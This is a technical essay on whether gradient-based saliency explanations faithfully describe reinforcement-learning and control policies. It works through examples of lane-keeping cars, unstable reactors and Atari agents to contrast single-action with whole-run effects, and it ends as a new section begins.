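# Faithfulness of Gradient-Based Explanations for Sequential Decision Policies

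## What these explanations are and what they could be faithful to

Gradient-based explanations use the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to each input as a measure of how much that input matters. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label, and later applied them to *policies*, which are learned functions that repeatedly choose an action and receive new information until a task ends. An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of the model, whether or not a person finds it convincing. For a classifier, this means being true of one output, but for a policy it could mean being true of one action or of everything that follows from that action.

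### A car that keeps its lane

For a car that steers itself along a motorway lane, the *state* is the full situation at one moment: position, speed, heading, road surface and other traffic. The car's computer has only part of this, an *observation*, such as a camera frame or a few numbers computed from one. The policy maps the observation to a steering angle or, if the actions come from a short list such as left, straight and right, to a probability for each action. The system is a *closed loop* because steering moves the car, which changes the next observation the policy acts on. A *run*, or *trajectory*, is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions until the drive ends.

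Most of the policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward after each step. The car might earn one point for every second inside its lane. The *return* is the total reward over a run. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

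$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over chance in the starting state, the environment and the policy itself. An action matters here only through the reward it brings and the states it leads to.

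### Three families of explanation

**Gradients.** For an output $S$ and an input $x$, the plain gradient is $\partial S/\partial x$. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe it as how much a change in each input dimension would change the output in a small neighbourhood of $x$. A policy with several outputs has one row of derivatives for each output, and these rows form the *policy Jacobian*. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists "Jacobian saliency", the derivative of the network's output scores with respect to a stack of screen images, among the methods used for game-playing agents. With one value per pixel, the result is an image called a *saliency map*.

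Two variants multiply the gradient by the size of the input. *Gradient times input* is $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

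The baseline represents the absence of whatever is in the input. The attributions add up exactly to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called *completeness*. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the formula still depends on those assumptions. The baseline is also a choice. Zero is sensible for a car whose inputs are its distance and angle from the centre line. For a camera image, the usual choice is a black frame, but it is less clear what a black frame means to a driver.

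A perturbation-based explanation alters part of the input, runs the network again and records the change in its output $S$. The simplest form, occlusion to zero, is $S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$. For example, one might cover part of a lane marking in a camera frame with a grey patch and measure how much the steering angle changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs a small region instead, and interprets the blur as added uncertainty about what is where. These methods don't need access to the network's internals, but they are slow when there are many regions to test. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) also shows that changing the patch size changes which parts of the same photograph come out as important.

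**Counterfactuals.** *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation by the part of the input that someone would have to modify to change the output. An example for the car is "had the heading been two degrees further right, the policy would have steered left". This statement alters the state to flip one action, and a single call to the policy can check it. People also use the word for statements about how a different sequence of actions would have changed the outcome, such as "had the car braked for three seconds before the bend, it would have stayed on the road". Checking this kind requires a simulator or a real drive.

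### When gradients and occlusion agree

Suppose the policy receives two numbers, the car's offset $y$ from the centre line in metres and its heading error $\theta$ in degrees, both positive to the left. It sets the steering angle in degrees by the linear rule

$$a = -4y - 1.5\,\theta .$$

With the car 0.1 m left of centre and pointing 2° left, the rule gives $-3.4$, a turn to the right. The gradient is $(-4, -1.5)$, and multiplying by the inputs gives $-0.4$ for offset and $-3.0$ for heading. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and subtracts the new steering value from the original, gives the same numbers: $-3.4 - (-3.0) = -0.4$ for offset and $-3.4 - (-0.4) = -3.0$ for heading. The two methods agree exactly for any linear policy $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, because the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, and every term except $w_i x_i$, including $b$, cancels in the occlusion difference.

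Even here the plain gradient and the product rank the inputs in opposite orders. The gradient puts offset first and the product puts heading first. Both are right. Ancona and colleagues call plain gradients *local* attributions, because they concern the effect of a tiny further change, and the products *global*, because they concern the contribution of the input's presence relative to a baseline. (The plain gradient also depends on units. With offset in centimetres its weight falls from 4 to 0.04.)

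For a nonlinear policy the two calculations part, and Ancona and colleagues give an identity that locates the reason:

$$S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_i \to \alpha x_i} d\alpha .$$

Occlusion is the input times the *average* gradient as that one input grows from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual value. If the slope changes between zero and that value, the two methods give different results. A steering limit is enough to change the slope. Suppose the car can never turn its wheels by more than 5°, so that the policy is the old rule cut off at $-5$ and $5$.

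| Offset, heading error | Steering | Gradient × input | Occlusion to zero | Integrated gradients (zero baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m, 2° | −3.4° | −0.4, −3.0 | −0.4, −3.0 | −0.4, −3.0 |
| 2 m, 0° | −5° | 0, 0 | −5, 0 | −5, 0 |
| 2 m, 4° | −5° | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −2.9, −2.1 |

In the middle row the policy has *saturated*. The steering is at its limit, so a slightly larger offset would not change it, and the gradient is zero even though the offset is the whole reason for the turn. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero even though the increase in $x$ caused the rise.

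The bottom row shows an *interaction*. Either input alone would hold the steering at its limit, so occlusion, which removes one input at a time, now gives neither any credit. Integrated gradients does divide the five degrees between them. A Shapley value, which averages an input's marginal contribution over all sets of the other inputs, would give each input 2.5 degrees. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that, in a similar example, preferring one division to the other is somewhat subjective.

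Whether a gradient is faithful also depends on the *size of the change* being explained. A policy that holds straight until the offset reaches half a metre and then swerves has a zero gradient at 0.49 m. That is correct for a change of a millimetre but badly misleading for an increase of two centimetres, which would make the policy swerve. Such sharp transitions are common in networks built from ReLU units. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that they are a root cause of the graininess of raw gradient maps, which people tend to attribute to noise. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, produces a cleaner map by averaging the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input, but by their analysis the result explains a smoother substitute for the network.

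No refinement of the formula fully removes the problem. Ancona and colleagues ask that the attributions of any $n$ inputs add up to the effect of removing those $n$ together. They prove that none of the methods in the table above can meet this requirement for every $n$ unless the model is linear. One number per input cannot represent joint effects, so each method captures the effects of some removals better than others. When they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, the pixels ranked highest by occlusion had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger combined effect.

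### One action or the whole run

An explanation has *action-level faithfulness* if it agrees with how the action at a given step depends on the input. It has *trajectory-level faithfulness* if it agrees with how the rest of the run, or its outcome, depends on the input. Everything in the table above concerns the action level. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by what they are meant to explain (a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation). A gradient taken at a single step falls in the last category.

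An explanation can be faithful to each action without being faithful to the run, because the run depends on more than the policy. Suppose glare shifts the measured offset by 30 cm for a single frame. The gradient correctly implies that the steering moves by 1.2°, but the policy corrects this when a clean frame arrives a fraction of a second later, and the drive continues as it would have without the glare. At the nose of an exit ramp, a steering change of a tenth of a degree may decide which side of the barrier the car passes, even though the gradient at that step is no larger than on an empty straight. The gradient leaves out how the road and the later actions amplify or absorb the change. For a smooth system, the chain rule through both policy and environment gives this effect as a derivative, the *closed-loop sensitivity*.

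Other gaps are unrelated to smoothness. If the policy picks the highest-scoring of three actions, an input can change all three scores without changing the choice, so the run stays the same. If the policy has a memory, an input can leave the current action unchanged but alter one that comes ten seconds later. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, add that an agent's decision may depend on delayed rewards that are not visible in the current state. They also note an ambiguity in agents whose network outputs estimate future reward. Each output combines the value of being in the state with the value of the particular action, so a map of what raises the output may show what makes the situation good but explain little about why the agent chose that action.

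What "the input" covers also matters. Someone can hide a lane marking in one camera frame, hide it in every frame of the drive, or scrape it off the road. A gradient at one step does not distinguish between these, although they are three different interventions on the run as a whole.

### The standard tests

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two most familiar tests. *Deletion* removes pixels in the order of the map's ranking, highest first, and plots the probability of the original answer. A good ranking makes the probability fall sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is a good score. *Insertion* adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so a large area is a good score. Neither test compares the map with what a person would have highlighted. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a test that rewarded maps for highlighting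 the car would penalise a map that correctly highlighted the road.

The two tests do not always favour the same map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion starts at the real image and stays near it, while insertion starts far away, and that insertion gives higher scores to maps that spread importance widely. Deletion can also skew comparisons between families of methods. If it removes one pixel at a time and fills it with black, its first step is the same calculation as occlusion to zero, so occlusion starts with an advantage that is little evidence of its merits. Huber and colleagues left out deletion because they thought it too similar to how perturbation maps are made. They used insertion to score 1,000 states from each of four Atari games, one state at a time, so theirs is an action-level test.

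The *parameter-randomisation test* of Adebayo and colleagues replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new map with the old. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Plain gradients passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its maps did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because multiplying by the input carries its shape into the map, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as randomisation began.

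This test can only rule methods out. A method that passes depends on the weights in some way, but that may still be the wrong way. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also varies with the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed too on purpose-built images with several objects.

There are fewer options for whole runs. Cheng and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. If they remove them while the agent is acting, the procedure is *re-execution*, and it applies at the trajectory level.

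Sundararajan and colleagues raised an objection in 2017 that applies to all tests that remove inputs. An image with scattered black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason even if the removed pixels were unimportant. The fill used in place of missing pixels can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they insert pixels onto a blurred canvas. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues still listed dependence on the fill and on the order of removal among the faults of these scores, and noted that the usual remedy, retraining the network on the altered images, takes a lot of computation.

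A closed loop can make this worse. A strange frame may produce a strange action that takes the car somewhere it never visited in training, where even the unaltered frames are unfamiliar. The return then falls for reasons that have little to do with the input under test. The plain gradient avoids the objection because it is computed at the real input, but it describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes. The objection still applies to integrated gradients, because the images along its path are mixtures of the real frame and the baseline.

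### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three published criteria need not agree on a ranking of methods, even when applied carefully. Their example is a model that scores 20 when its four on-off inputs are all on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. In this example, *infidelity* is the mean squared gap between the attributions and those four drops. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when only the two highest-ranked inputs stay on, and *comprehensiveness* is the fall when those two are switched off.

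| Attributions to inputs 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one of the three criteria. The top row is exactly what occlusion to zero would produce, and it ranks last on the other two. The model is also well behaved, in that switching an input on never lowers its score.

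This proves that such reversals can happen in prediction models, but not how often they happen in practice. Shanklin and colleagues' diagnosis still seems right. A faithful explanation must be correct about the model, but a list of attributions can be read in several ways, and each criterion tests one of them. The list might be a forecast of what happens when each input changes, a list of inputs that are necessary for the output, or a list of inputs that are sufficient for it.

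A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alteration, the output and the scoring rule. The same argument applies to explanations of a policy's individual actions, with the policy's preference for the chosen action as the score. Explaining a run requires further choices, because the output is now the return or some later state, and the alteration could last one step or the whole drive. Shanklin and colleagues would base such choices on how the explanation will be used. An engineer tracing a single odd twitch of the wheel has good reason to ask about the action, while an investigator who wants to know why the car left the road has reason to ask about the run instead of, or as well as, the action.

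## A small controller worked by hand: one step against the whole run

An investigator trying to explain why a car left the road needs to know how a steering change at one step affected later steps. Calculus gives the answer for small changes, and when the system's state is a single number, a reader can do the whole calculation by hand.

### What a small change does next

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $u_t=\pi(x_t)$ the action, and $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ the rule by which the environment produces the next state. (Control engineers write $x$ and $u$ where reinforcement learning has $s$ and $a$.) Suppose for now that the policy receives the state exactly, and that a gust of wind shifts the state by a small amount $\delta x_t$. The environment carries some of this forward by itself, which adds $f_x\,\delta x_t$ to the next state, where a subscript stands for a derivative. The policy also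 responds. Its action changes by $\pi_x\,\delta x_t$, where $\pi_x$ is the policy Jacobian, and the changed action adds a further $f_u\pi_x\,\delta x_t$. Together,

$$\delta x_{t+1} = (f_x + f_u\,\pi_x)\,\delta x_t .$$

The same happens at every later step, with the derivatives taken at the states the run has reached by then. If $M_t$ stands for the bracket at step $t$, the change after $k$ steps is

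$$\delta x_{t+k} = M_{t+k-1}\cdots M_{t+1}\,M_t\;\delta x_t .$$

This product is the closed-loop sensitivity of the later state. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, compare the bracketed term with $f_x$ alone, which governs how a disturbance grows when the actions are fixed in advance.

A gradient explanation gives $\pi_x$, which is only one factor in the product. Whether a large entry in $\pi_x$ matters to the run depends on $f_u$, the effect of the action on the state. On sheet ice, the steering may respond strongly to the lane offset but barely move the car. The effect on the run also depends on $f_x$, because the two terms in the bracket can cancel. Good feedback makes them cancel, so a policy with large derivatives may have a small closed-loop sensitivity. If the policy receives a camera image $o=h(x)$ instead of the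 state, $\pi_x$ becomes $\pi_o h_x$, the derivative with respect to the pixels times the effect of the state on the pixels. The policy may be very sensitive to the pixels under an opaque smudge on the lens, but those pixels contribute nothing to the feedback loop because the car's movement doesn't change them.

The derivative of the return follows from the same reasoning in reverse. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, write it for a deterministic system as

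$$V_x = r_x + r_u\,\pi_x + \gamma\,V'_{x'}\,(f_x + f_u\,\pi_x),$$

where $V$ is the return from the present step onwards, $V'$ the return from the next step onwards, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The calculation starts at the last step, beyond which there is no more return to affect, and works back to the first. In the words of control theory $V_x$ is a *costate*. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes it as the immediate effect of the state on the reward plus the future effect, pushed backward through the environment's derivative. The idea is older than deep learning: *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) points to the same derivative in differential dynamic programming, a planning method from 1970.

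If only the policy's reading is wrong, by an amount $e$ at one step, the state itself has not moved and $f_x$ drops out of that step. The effect on the return is

$$(r_u + \gamma\,V'_{x'}\,f_u)\;\pi_x\,e .$$

The gradient explanation is the factor $\pi_x$. The bracket in front of it is the effect on the return of changing this one action while the policy responds normally afterwards. *Learn for Variation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a drone to collect data from scattered users, makes a related distinction between the sensitivity to a single action, treated as a free choice, and the closed-loop recursion. Training the drone's policy requires the recursion because the states the drone reaches depend on the policy.

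Both formulas require derivatives of the environment. A physics simulator may provide them, but an Atari emulator does not. One can instead differentiate a learned model of the environment, although Heess and colleagues warn that errors in its derivatives compound as the recursion multiplies them.

If a policy has memory, the state must also include what the policy has stored. Otherwise the product misses every effect that passes through the memory. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, trained small Transformer policies to fly a simulated quadrotor and blocked chosen routes in the derivative without altering the flights. When they blocked every route through an observation, which removes the $f_u\pi_x$ term, the final tracking error rose by 51% to 107% on average, depending on how well the policy could observe its velocity. Their likely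 explanation is that training no longer accounted for how the policy's own reactions shape later states. The routes through memory mattered only when the velocity reading was noisy or missing, and the size of the gradient along each route did not predict which route was most important for training. These results concern training, but they are a reason not to judge a route's importance by the size of its derivative at one moment.

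### A strong response can leave a small trace

Suppose one controller looks after two separate chemical reactors, and let $x$ be the difference between a reactor's temperature and its target. Left alone, the difference grows by 20% a step. Heating or cooling $u$ adds to it, so that

$$x' = 1.2x + u,$$

where $x'$ is the value at the next step. The controller is strict with one reactor and uses $u=-1.1x$, which gives $x'=0.1x$. For the other it uses $u=-0.3x$, which gives $x'=0.9x$. Call these the tight loop and the loose loop.

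Now let both reactors sit exactly on target while both sensors read 1 degree too high for a single step. The action moves by 1.1 in the tight loop and by 0.3 in the loose one. A gradient explanation ranks the tight loop's reading well ahead, and as a statement about the actions it is perfectly correct. The temperatures then go wrong by 1.1, 0.11, 0.011 and so on in the tight loop, and by 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on in the loose one. Summed over a long run, the displacement is

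$$\frac{1.1}{1-0.1}=1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.3}{1-0.9}=3.0 ,$$

so the ranking reverses. The backward recursion gives the same figures. With the summed displacement as the return and no discounting, $V_x = 1 + 0.1\,V_x$ in the tight loop and $V_x = 1 + 0.9\,V_x$ in the loose one, which gives 1.11 and 10. Multiplying these by the gradients 1.1 and 0.3 gives 1.22 and 3.0 again. The gradient explanation leaves out the 1.11 and the 10.

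The reversal holds for any two different gains $K$ above 0.2 and at most 1.2 in $u=-Kx$. The summed displacement is $K/(K-0.2)$, which falls as $K$ rises, so the loop with the larger gradient has the smaller total. A larger $K$ makes the controller respond more strongly to an error, but it also removes the error faster. The reversal depends on the reactors being unstable, so that a difference grows without control. If the difference stayed constant without control ($x'=x+u$), the total would be 1 for every $K$ up to 1. If it shrank by a tenth each step, the total would be $K/(K+0.1)$ for $K$ up to 0.9, which rises with $K$, and the two rankings would agree.

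The order of the two loops also depends on how the outcome is measured. The loose loop's running total overtakes the tight loop's only at the fifth step, so a run of four steps would keep the order given by the gradient. A discount factor below about 0.83 would also keep it. So would squaring the displacements before adding them, as control engineers often do, which gives totals of 1.22 for the tight loop and 0.47 for the loose one.

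### Wrong readings and real changes

In the calculation above the sensors were wrong and the reactors were fine. A real change in temperature has a different effect.

| | Tight loop | Loose loop |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy gradient | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier per step, $f_x+f_u\pi_x$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reading wrong by 1 for one step: summed displacement | 1.22 | 3.0 |
| Reading wrong by 1 at every step: eventual offset | 1.22 | 3.0 |
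| Temperature itself moved by 1: summed displacement | 1.11 | 10 |

The last row counts the initial degree. The two middle results agree because a lasting sensor error adds a new series of effects at each step, and in a linear system these effects sum. A real change of one degree raises the ratio between the loops from about 2.5:1 to 9:1. The derivative $\pi_x$ describes the policy's response to its input, whatever the cause. Blanking out an input changes only the reading, but moving the object that the sensor measures also changes the state, which has its own effects.

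The difference becomes extreme when the controller saturates. Let the reactor's equipment deliver at most one unit of heating or cooling:

$$x' = 1.2x + \mathrm{clip}(-x,\,-1,\,1).$$

The clip function returns $-x$ when that lies between $-1$ and 1, and otherwise the nearer limit. Within 1 degree of the target, the loop follows $x'=0.2x$ and settles fast. More than 1 degree above the target, cooling is at full power and $x'=1.2x-1$. In that range, a reactor exactly 5 degrees above the target stays there, and any distance from 5 grows by 20% a step, so two runs that start at 4.9 and 5.1 move apart.

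| | Start at 4.9 | Start at 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | −1 | −1 |
| Policy gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients of the action, zero baseline | −1 | −1 |
| Temperature difference after 20 steps | 1.17 | 8.83 |
| Temperature difference after 30 steps | almost 0 | 28.7 |
| Derivative of the state after 20 steps | 38 | 38 |
| Derivative of the state after 30 steps | 0.00002 | 237 |

The policy takes the same action at starting points 4.9 and 5.1, and its gradient is zero at both, but only the run from 4.9 recovers.

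The zero gradient correctly describes how the action responds to the sensor reading, even for large errors. At 4.9, the reading could be too high by any amount, or too low by up to 3.9 degrees, and the action would stay at $-1$. A 0.2-degree error in the reading therefore changes nothing in the run, while a 0.2-degree change in the temperature itself loses the reactor. With $\pi_x=0$, the multiplier $f_x+f_u\pi_x$ is 1.2, the same as if no controller were responding, so over 20 such steps a change in temperature grows by a factor of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. A blank spot in a saliency map may therefore mark either an irrelevant input or a point where the policy has no more correction to give.

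Integrated gradients fix part of this problem. On the path from a reading of 0, the gradient is $-1$ over the first degree and zero after that, so the attribution is $-1$, which credits the reading with the whole action. Occlusion to zero gives the same answer. With a baseline of 3 degrees, which also produces full cooling, the attribution would be zero again. Even with the zero baseline, the attribution is also $-1$ at 5.1, so it does not distinguish the recoverable state from the lost one. Distinguishing them requires applying integrated gradients to a later temperature as a function of the starting temperature. After 20 steps, this gives 1.17 for the recoverable state and 8.83 for the lost one. With a single input, however, completeness makes the attribution equal to the difference between two runs, which is easier to get by running the simulator twice.

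Re-execution also shows that the recovery depends on the reading taken when the temperature is 4.9. The local gradient misses this because small changes in the reading have no effect. If the reading drops to zero for that one step, the cooling switches off, the temperature rises to 5.88, and the run is lost. Any reading below 0.88 at that step would also lose the run.

### When one step is enough

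In the tight loop, 90% of the summed displacement (1.1 out of 1.22) occurs at the first step, compared with 10% in the loose loop. If every part of a system contracts as fast as the tight loop, the immediate effect of an action is nearly all there is to explain. Even then, calculating how a change in the action changes the run requires $f_u$ and the weight of each quantity in the outcome. The change must also be small enough not to cross a limit, and the policy must be smooth enough for its slope to hold over a change of that size.

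In *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization*, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023) prove that if feedback stabilises the linearised system, the error of the linear approximation does not grow exponentially with the length of the run. Without feedback, it can. For the same trajectory of length $T$, the gradient of the cost with respect to a fixed script of actions can be larger by a factor of $e^T$ than the gradient with feedback in place. Someone who differentiates a whole run can therefore get very different gradients depending on whether they let the policy respond or freeze its actions.

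The structure of some systems limits how fast their derivatives grow. The drone studied by Wang, Chen and colleagues adds each movement to its position, so an early displacement persists without multiplying. They show that the derivatives in their model grow at most polynomially with the length of the mission.

### When the derivative of the whole run misleads

Even the full closed-loop sensitivity can mislead, as the saturated reactor shows. At 20 steps the derivative from 4.9 is 38, and it predicts the effect of starting 0.2 degrees higher exactly (7.67 degrees). At 30 steps the derivative is 0.00002, because the run has by then come back within a degree of the target, where each step multiplies a change by 0.2. A derivative this small suggests that the starting temperature hardly matters, but a run that starts 0.2 degrees higher ends at 28.7. The derivative is accurate only for increases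 of less than 0.1 degrees.

An all-or-nothing outcome is worse. If the return is 1 for a reactor that recovers and 0 for one that does not, its derivative is zero at 4.9 and 5.1 and undefined at 5. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step function to show that averaging does not help. With random noise added to the input, the average outcome has a well-defined, nonzero slope, but every sampled derivative is zero, and so is their average. Because the samples do not vary, their spread gives no sign of the error. Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp makes the average derivative correct in expectation, but estimates from a small number of samples are still unreliable. The paper illustrates this with a number that is almost always 0 and very rarely enormous. If such a number equals 1,000 with probability one in a thousand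 and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but about 95% of batches of 50 draws contain only zeros.

Jumps like this are common wherever objects touch. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that discontinuities at contact make simulator gradients wrong, and that the gradients are zero between objects that do not touch. If a gripper closes a millimetre short of a cup, the derivative of the cup's position with respect to the gripper's position is zero, even though the grasp failed because of that gap.

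How much this matters in practice is less settled. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, 2026) confirmed the bias in the test problems of Suh and colleagues. On standard robotics tasks, however, they trained policies well by controlling the *variance* of the gradients at each time step, without checking for discontinuities, and concluded that the bias played a minimal role there. Training averages over many runs, but an explanation of one accident has only one run to work from, and its derivative is weak evidence if derivatives vary wildly between nearly identical runs.

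The usual measure of such instability is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a tiny change grows or shrinks over a long run. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define the largest exponent as

$$\lambda_{\max} = \limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\limsup_{\|\delta x_0\|\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\|\delta x_t\|}{\|\delta x_0\|} .$$

The exponent is $\log 0.1=-2.3$ for the tight loop and $\log 0.9=-0.11$ for the loose one. For the saturated reactor, it is $\log 1.2=+0.18$ when started at 5.1 but $\log 0.2=-1.6$ when started at 4.9, because the 21 steps of early growth don't affect the long-run average. A system with a negative exponent can therefore still go through a dangerous period early on. A positive exponent does not necessarily mean chaos either. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within bounds, whereas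 the overheating reactor's temperature rises without limit. As *Gradient Flossing* (2023) explains for recurrent neural networks, derivatives carried back through many steps explode when the exponent is positive and vanish when it is negative.

When a run is endless and its return is discounted, the derivative may not exist. Wang, Herbert and Gao show that small changes alter the return at most proportionally as long as a disturbance grows more slowly than the discount factor shrinks later rewards, that is, as long as $\lambda_{\max}<-\log\gamma$. Above that threshold the guarantee fails. In their example, the state is a number between $-1$ and 1. The policy multiplies it by $\theta>1$ at each step until it reaches a limit, and the cost at each step is its distance from zero. With $\theta=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a start at exactly zero has a total discounted cost of 0. A start at one millionth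 reaches the limit after 20 steps and has a total of about 1.4, compared with 10 for the worst possible start. The total rises so steeply near zero that it has no finite slope there.

Long but finite runs through differentiable physics have derivatives, which may be of little use. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, call them formally "correct" and show what they look like for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They differentiated with respect to the policy's weights, but the same product of step-by-step multipliers appears in the formula. As runs lengthened, the variance of the gradient across random seeds grew exponentially, even where the average outcome was a smooth function of the weights. Training on gradients passed back through 400 steps failed despite an extensive search for good settings. Cutting the gradient off after fewer steps worked, though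 only within a narrow range of lengths. The cause was visible in the multipliers. With an ordinary random start for the policy's weights, many of their eigenvalues were larger than 1 in size. When the researchers shrank those weights a hundredfold, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradients stayed under control. (Both were untrained policies; the sensitivity of trained walkers is a separate measurement.)

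Eigenvalues below 1 are reassuring, but they don't prove safety. A two-by-two matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left has both eigenvalues at 0.5, yet it can turn a disturbance of size 1 into one of about size 10 before the disturbance dies away.

Metz and colleagues recommend falling back on black-box methods, which change something by a finite amount and compare outcomes over many runs. They are writing about training, but the advice also applies to explanation. When the average outcome responds smoothly to a change but individual runs do not, we can measure the average response directly by running the system many times.

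### Explaining controller and plant together

One way to use linear approximation without reporting a bare derivative is to ask what the controller behaves *as if* it were trying to achieve. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, object that standard attribution methods treat the controller as a static function and ignore its interplay with the plant, the engineers' word for the system under control. Their method starts from recorded runs of the two working together, all close to the run that needs explaining. If the plant is unknown, they fit a linear model $x'=Ax+Bu$ to those runs. They then search for two sets of weights, $Q$ on squared state errors and $R$ on squared actions, such that the controller that minimises

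$$\sum_k \big(x_k^{\top}Q\,x_k + u_k^{\top}R\,u_k\big)$$

would have produced the recorded runs. The weights are the explanation. They express how much the controller appears to care about each error compared with the effort of correcting it. Only their ratio has meaning, because doubling both leaves the best controller unchanged.

The tests used model predictive controllers, which plan a fixed number of steps ahead at every step, with weights set by the researchers. For a linear system with two state variables, they chose weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on the errors and 1 on each action. When the controller planned 10 steps ahead, the method recovered error weights of 0.27 and 0.11. When it planned only 5 steps ahead, the method returned 0.014 and 0.041. These values put far less weight on the errors and reverse their order of priority. Simulated runs with them still matched the real controller's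 behaviour better than runs with the specified weights, so the specification was a misleading guide to what the controller did in the loop.

For an inverted pendulum, the explanation depended on the pendulum's position. With $R$ fixed at 1 and each state variable weighted separately, the fitted weights on angle and speed were 64 and 49 near the upright position, but 29 and 20 near the horizontal. Porcari and colleagues think this means the controller uses effort more sparingly when the pendulum is horizontal, where holding it takes a larger input. Including a weight on the product of angle and speed gave a closer match to the upright runs.

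Such an explanation fits the tight loop but not the loose one. If the run never ends, the tight loop's $u=-1.1x$ is exactly the best response to a weight of 9.68 on the squared temperature error and 1 on the squared action. The loose loop's $u=-0.3x$ is not the best response to any such weights, because even a controller designed only to minimize effort while keeping the temperature from running away would use $u=-0.37x$. The method would have to return the nearest set of weights it could find, and only a comparison of simulated and recorded runs would reveal the misfit. Porcari and colleagues make such comparisons for both of their systems. They did not try the method on a learned policy, and they leave strongly nonlinear systems, where a linear model may be too crude, to future work.

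## Atari and chess agents: gradient maps against perturbation maps

Many early explanations of learned policies concerned agents that play Atari 2600 games from pixels. In 2016, two groups, led by Ziyu Wang and Tom Zahavy, applied the Jacobian saliency map from image classification to these agents. These maps use the derivative of either the predicted reward for an action or the probability of choosing it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), by Sam Greydanus and three colleagues, considered these maps generally poor and replaced the derivative with a local blur. Such perturbation maps then became more common, as Huber and colleagues noted in 2022.

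### Blurring instead of differentiating

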